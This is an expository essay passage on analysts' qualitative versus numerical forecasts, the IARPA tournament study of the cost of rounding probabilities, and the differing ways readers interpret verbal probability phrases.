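Xiao and Zang's paper grew out of an earlier draft about analysts' conservative bias, and conservatism is still the most obvious alternative to their explanation. A cautious analyst may know quite precisely that earnings will be about $2.10 and still publish $2.00. She might be reluctant to move far from her last forecast or from what other analysts expect, or want to stay on good terms with managers, who like to announce better results than analysts predicted. The tone of her written report would then reflect her real opinion and so predict the error in her published forecast.

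The tests with vague language and high uncertainty do not clearly separate Xiao and Zang's explanation from caution. An analyst who avoids committing herself to a number is likely to avoid committing herself in words too, so caution would also produce vague prose next to a forecast that is too timid. Uncertainty also gives a cautious analyst more reason to wait. Later revisions fit both explanations, because the analyst may have learned something more precise or may only have moved her forecast to what she already believed. The sentences that analysts themselves call vague support Xiao and Zang's explanation more, since a writer who wanted to hide an exact opinion would have less reason to call her information vague.

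Analysts may also overreact to qualitative information. According to Wu (2026), in *Discussion of "Analysts' Belief Formation in Their Own Words"*, Shikun Ke used the text of analysts' reports to study how they form beliefs and found that they overreact more to qualitative topics, such as research and marketing, than to others. Analysts overreact when they change a forecast by more than the news justifies, for example by raising it after good news to a level the company then fails to reach. If analysts do this with qualitative news, their figures reflect it too strongly, whereas Xiao and Zang conclude that the figures reflect it too weakly.

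Both could be right if analysts exaggerate the qualitative news they include in a forecast and leave out the rest. Scoring the tone of each topic separately would help settle this. If favourable prose about research predicts disappointing earnings, while favourable prose about other subjects predicts good ones, a single tone score mixes two opposite effects. Either way, Ke's result casts some doubt on the idea that analysts keep qualitative knowledge out of their numbers because they cannot quantify it, since they seem to quantify some of it, though badly.

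None of these studies had analysts put a number on what they had expressed only in words. A large forecasting tournament came closer, because participants gave exact probabilities for events that many experts thought nobody could quantify.

### What rounding costs a forecaster

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, sponsored tournaments in which volunteers gave numerical probabilities for world events, such as North Korea testing a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, analysed 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions. They rounded the forecasts to coarser steps, to imitate probabilities given in words, and measured how much less accurate they became.

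They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which is the squared penalty from Lindley's argument, so lower scores are better. For the rounding, they divided the scale from 0 to 100% in four ways that match how American intelligence reports express uncertainty, and replaced each forecast with the middle of its category:

- *Two categories*, for phrases such as "we assess" or "we judge", which imply only that a claim is more likely true than false.
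- *Three categories*, for low, moderate and high confidence.
- *Seven equal categories*, for a set of phrases from "remote" to "almost certain".
- *Seven unequal categories*, for the official scale of 2015, on which "even chance" means 45% to 55% and "remote" means 1% to 5%.

Rounding does not always make forecasts worse. With two categories, a forecast of 60% becomes 75%. If events with this forecast happen 60% of the time, the average score rises from 0.24 to 0.26, which is worse. If they happen 75% of the time, it falls from 0.21 to 0.19. So rounding hurts only if the differences between forecasts within a category reflect real differences in how often events happen.

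*precision of sets of forecasts*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, considers a test that adds small random errors to the log odds of each forecast, log(p/(1 − p)), and scores it again. With a logarithmic score, errors with variance v add about v × p(1 − p)/2 to the penalty, whether or not the event happens. The added penalty would be the same for a good forecaster and a bad one who gave the same probabilities, so this test, unlike rounding, cannot show whose precision is real.

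The table gives each group's average Brier score and the average percentage by which rounding worsened it. *Superforecasters* are people the organisers ranked in the top 2% in one of the years.

| Group | Brier score | Seven unequal | Seven equal | Three | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
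| Trained people in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The huge percentage losses for superforecasters partly reflect how the researchers measured loss. Someone who gives an event a 2% chance scores 0.0004 if it does not happen. Rounding the forecast to 25% raises the score to 0.0625, 156 times as much, although both forecasts were on the right side of 50%. With two categories, the median loss for superforecasters was 142%, far below the average of 562% but still large. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. The difference between 2% and 25% matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to prepare for a massacre or a war.

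Most forecasters lost almost no accuracy when the researchers rounded their forecasts to seven well-chosen categories. Rounding to the official scale reduced their accuracy by less than 1%, and rounding to seven equal steps usually made their most extreme forecasts slightly more accurate, because many people who say 0% or 100% are too sure of themselves.

Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of equal categories into which forecasts could be rounded without significantly worsening the typical score. It averaged 6.1 across the questions and was above seven for 42% of them. The average superforecaster could use 11.3 categories, each about nine percentage points wide. This partly supports Xiao and Zang's complaint about a 73% chance for the Pfizer drug, because even the best forecasters in the tournament would have had trouble showing that their 73% meant something different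 from 70%. But the unsupported digit does little harm. For a forecaster whose probabilities match the frequencies, rounding 73% to 70% worsens the score by only 0.0009 on average, too little to detect in a few hundred forecasts. On their own, forecasters gave a multiple of ten 49% of the time and another multiple of five 25% of the time.

Forecasters' ability to make fine distinctions did not depend on education or skill with numbers. It was greater among those who had answered more questions, though part of this difference may arise only because more data make small losses easier to detect. The organisers also randomly assigned some forecasters to a one-hour course on probability and some to teams, and each raised the number of useful categories by more than half a category. If an hour of training makes someone's probabilities more informative, her earlier difficulty in giving them was at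 least partly due to lack of practice.

This is strong evidence against the common view that nobody can usefully quantify unique and complicated events. Keynes thought in 1937 that there was no basis for calculating the probability of matters such as a European war. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention the reply that every event is unique in some way, so whether it has a probability depends on which class of events we compare it with. The tournament shows that people's choices of class, whatever they were based on, led to numbers that contained more information than coarse categories, but it does not show which class is correct.

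The study is much weaker evidence about vagueness. IARPA required every question to be precise enough for judges to record the outcome, so the forecasters never had to put a probability on a "blockbuster" or a company "doing well". Their difficulty was that they didn't know the odds. The forecasts also looked ahead only 76 days on average, whereas an analyst who praises a new drug is thinking several years ahead. Nobody in the study expressed probabilities in words. The rounded forecasts stand for phrases that officials have defined by numerical ranges, and the calculation assumes that every reader takes such a phrase to mean the middle of its range.

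### How people read "likely"

Real readers differ much more than that. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%, but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Friedman and colleagues recount that the officer who drafted the report expected readers to understand this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

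Ten years earlier, American intelligence analysts had written that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the group, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind when they agreed on the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses seven phrases with official numerical meanings, such as "very likely" for a probability above 90%. Readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, and their interpretations varied widely, partly according to their views on climate change. When the sentences gave both the phrase and its numerical range, readers agreed more with each other and with the panel.

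The Bayesian listener can rely on experience only if speakers use a word in similar ways. If one expert uses "serious possibility" to mean 20% and another uses it to mean 80%, a stranger learns very little from the phrase alone, though someone who had read many of one expert's reports could learn what he means by it. For the same reason, the tournament figures probably understate what forecasters lose by using undefined phrases.

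Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues reported in 1993 that most people prefer to receive probabilities as numbers but to give them in words. So an analyst who writes "strong prospects" instead of "80%" may just share this preference, and her choice is not good evidence that she couldn't have given a number. Words also protect the speaker because, as Friedman and colleagues point out, nobody can score a "high confidence" forecast without knowing whether it meant 70% or 90%.

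Budescu and Wallsten also proposed that people try to match the precision of their language to the precision of what they know, using numbers for the spin of a wheel and words for a matter of opinion. The analysts' sentences fit this well, since they contained figures much less often when the analysts called their information vague. On this account, a reader of "strong prospects" learns both that the analyst is optimistic and that she does not consider her optimism exact, which "80%" would hide. She could convey both in numbers by writing "somewhere between 60% and 90%", as defenders of credal sets would recommend.

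Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested a common objection to numbers, that they make people overconfident, in survey experiments with national security professionals. Contrary to the objection, people who received numerical probabilities were more cautious about risky actions and more willing to gather further information. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were poor at estimating. Barbara Mellers, who co-wrote the tournament study, told the Holocaust Museum that concerns about false precision "can be real", but that in geopolitical forecasting the greater loss comes from discarding what the most accurate forecasters know.
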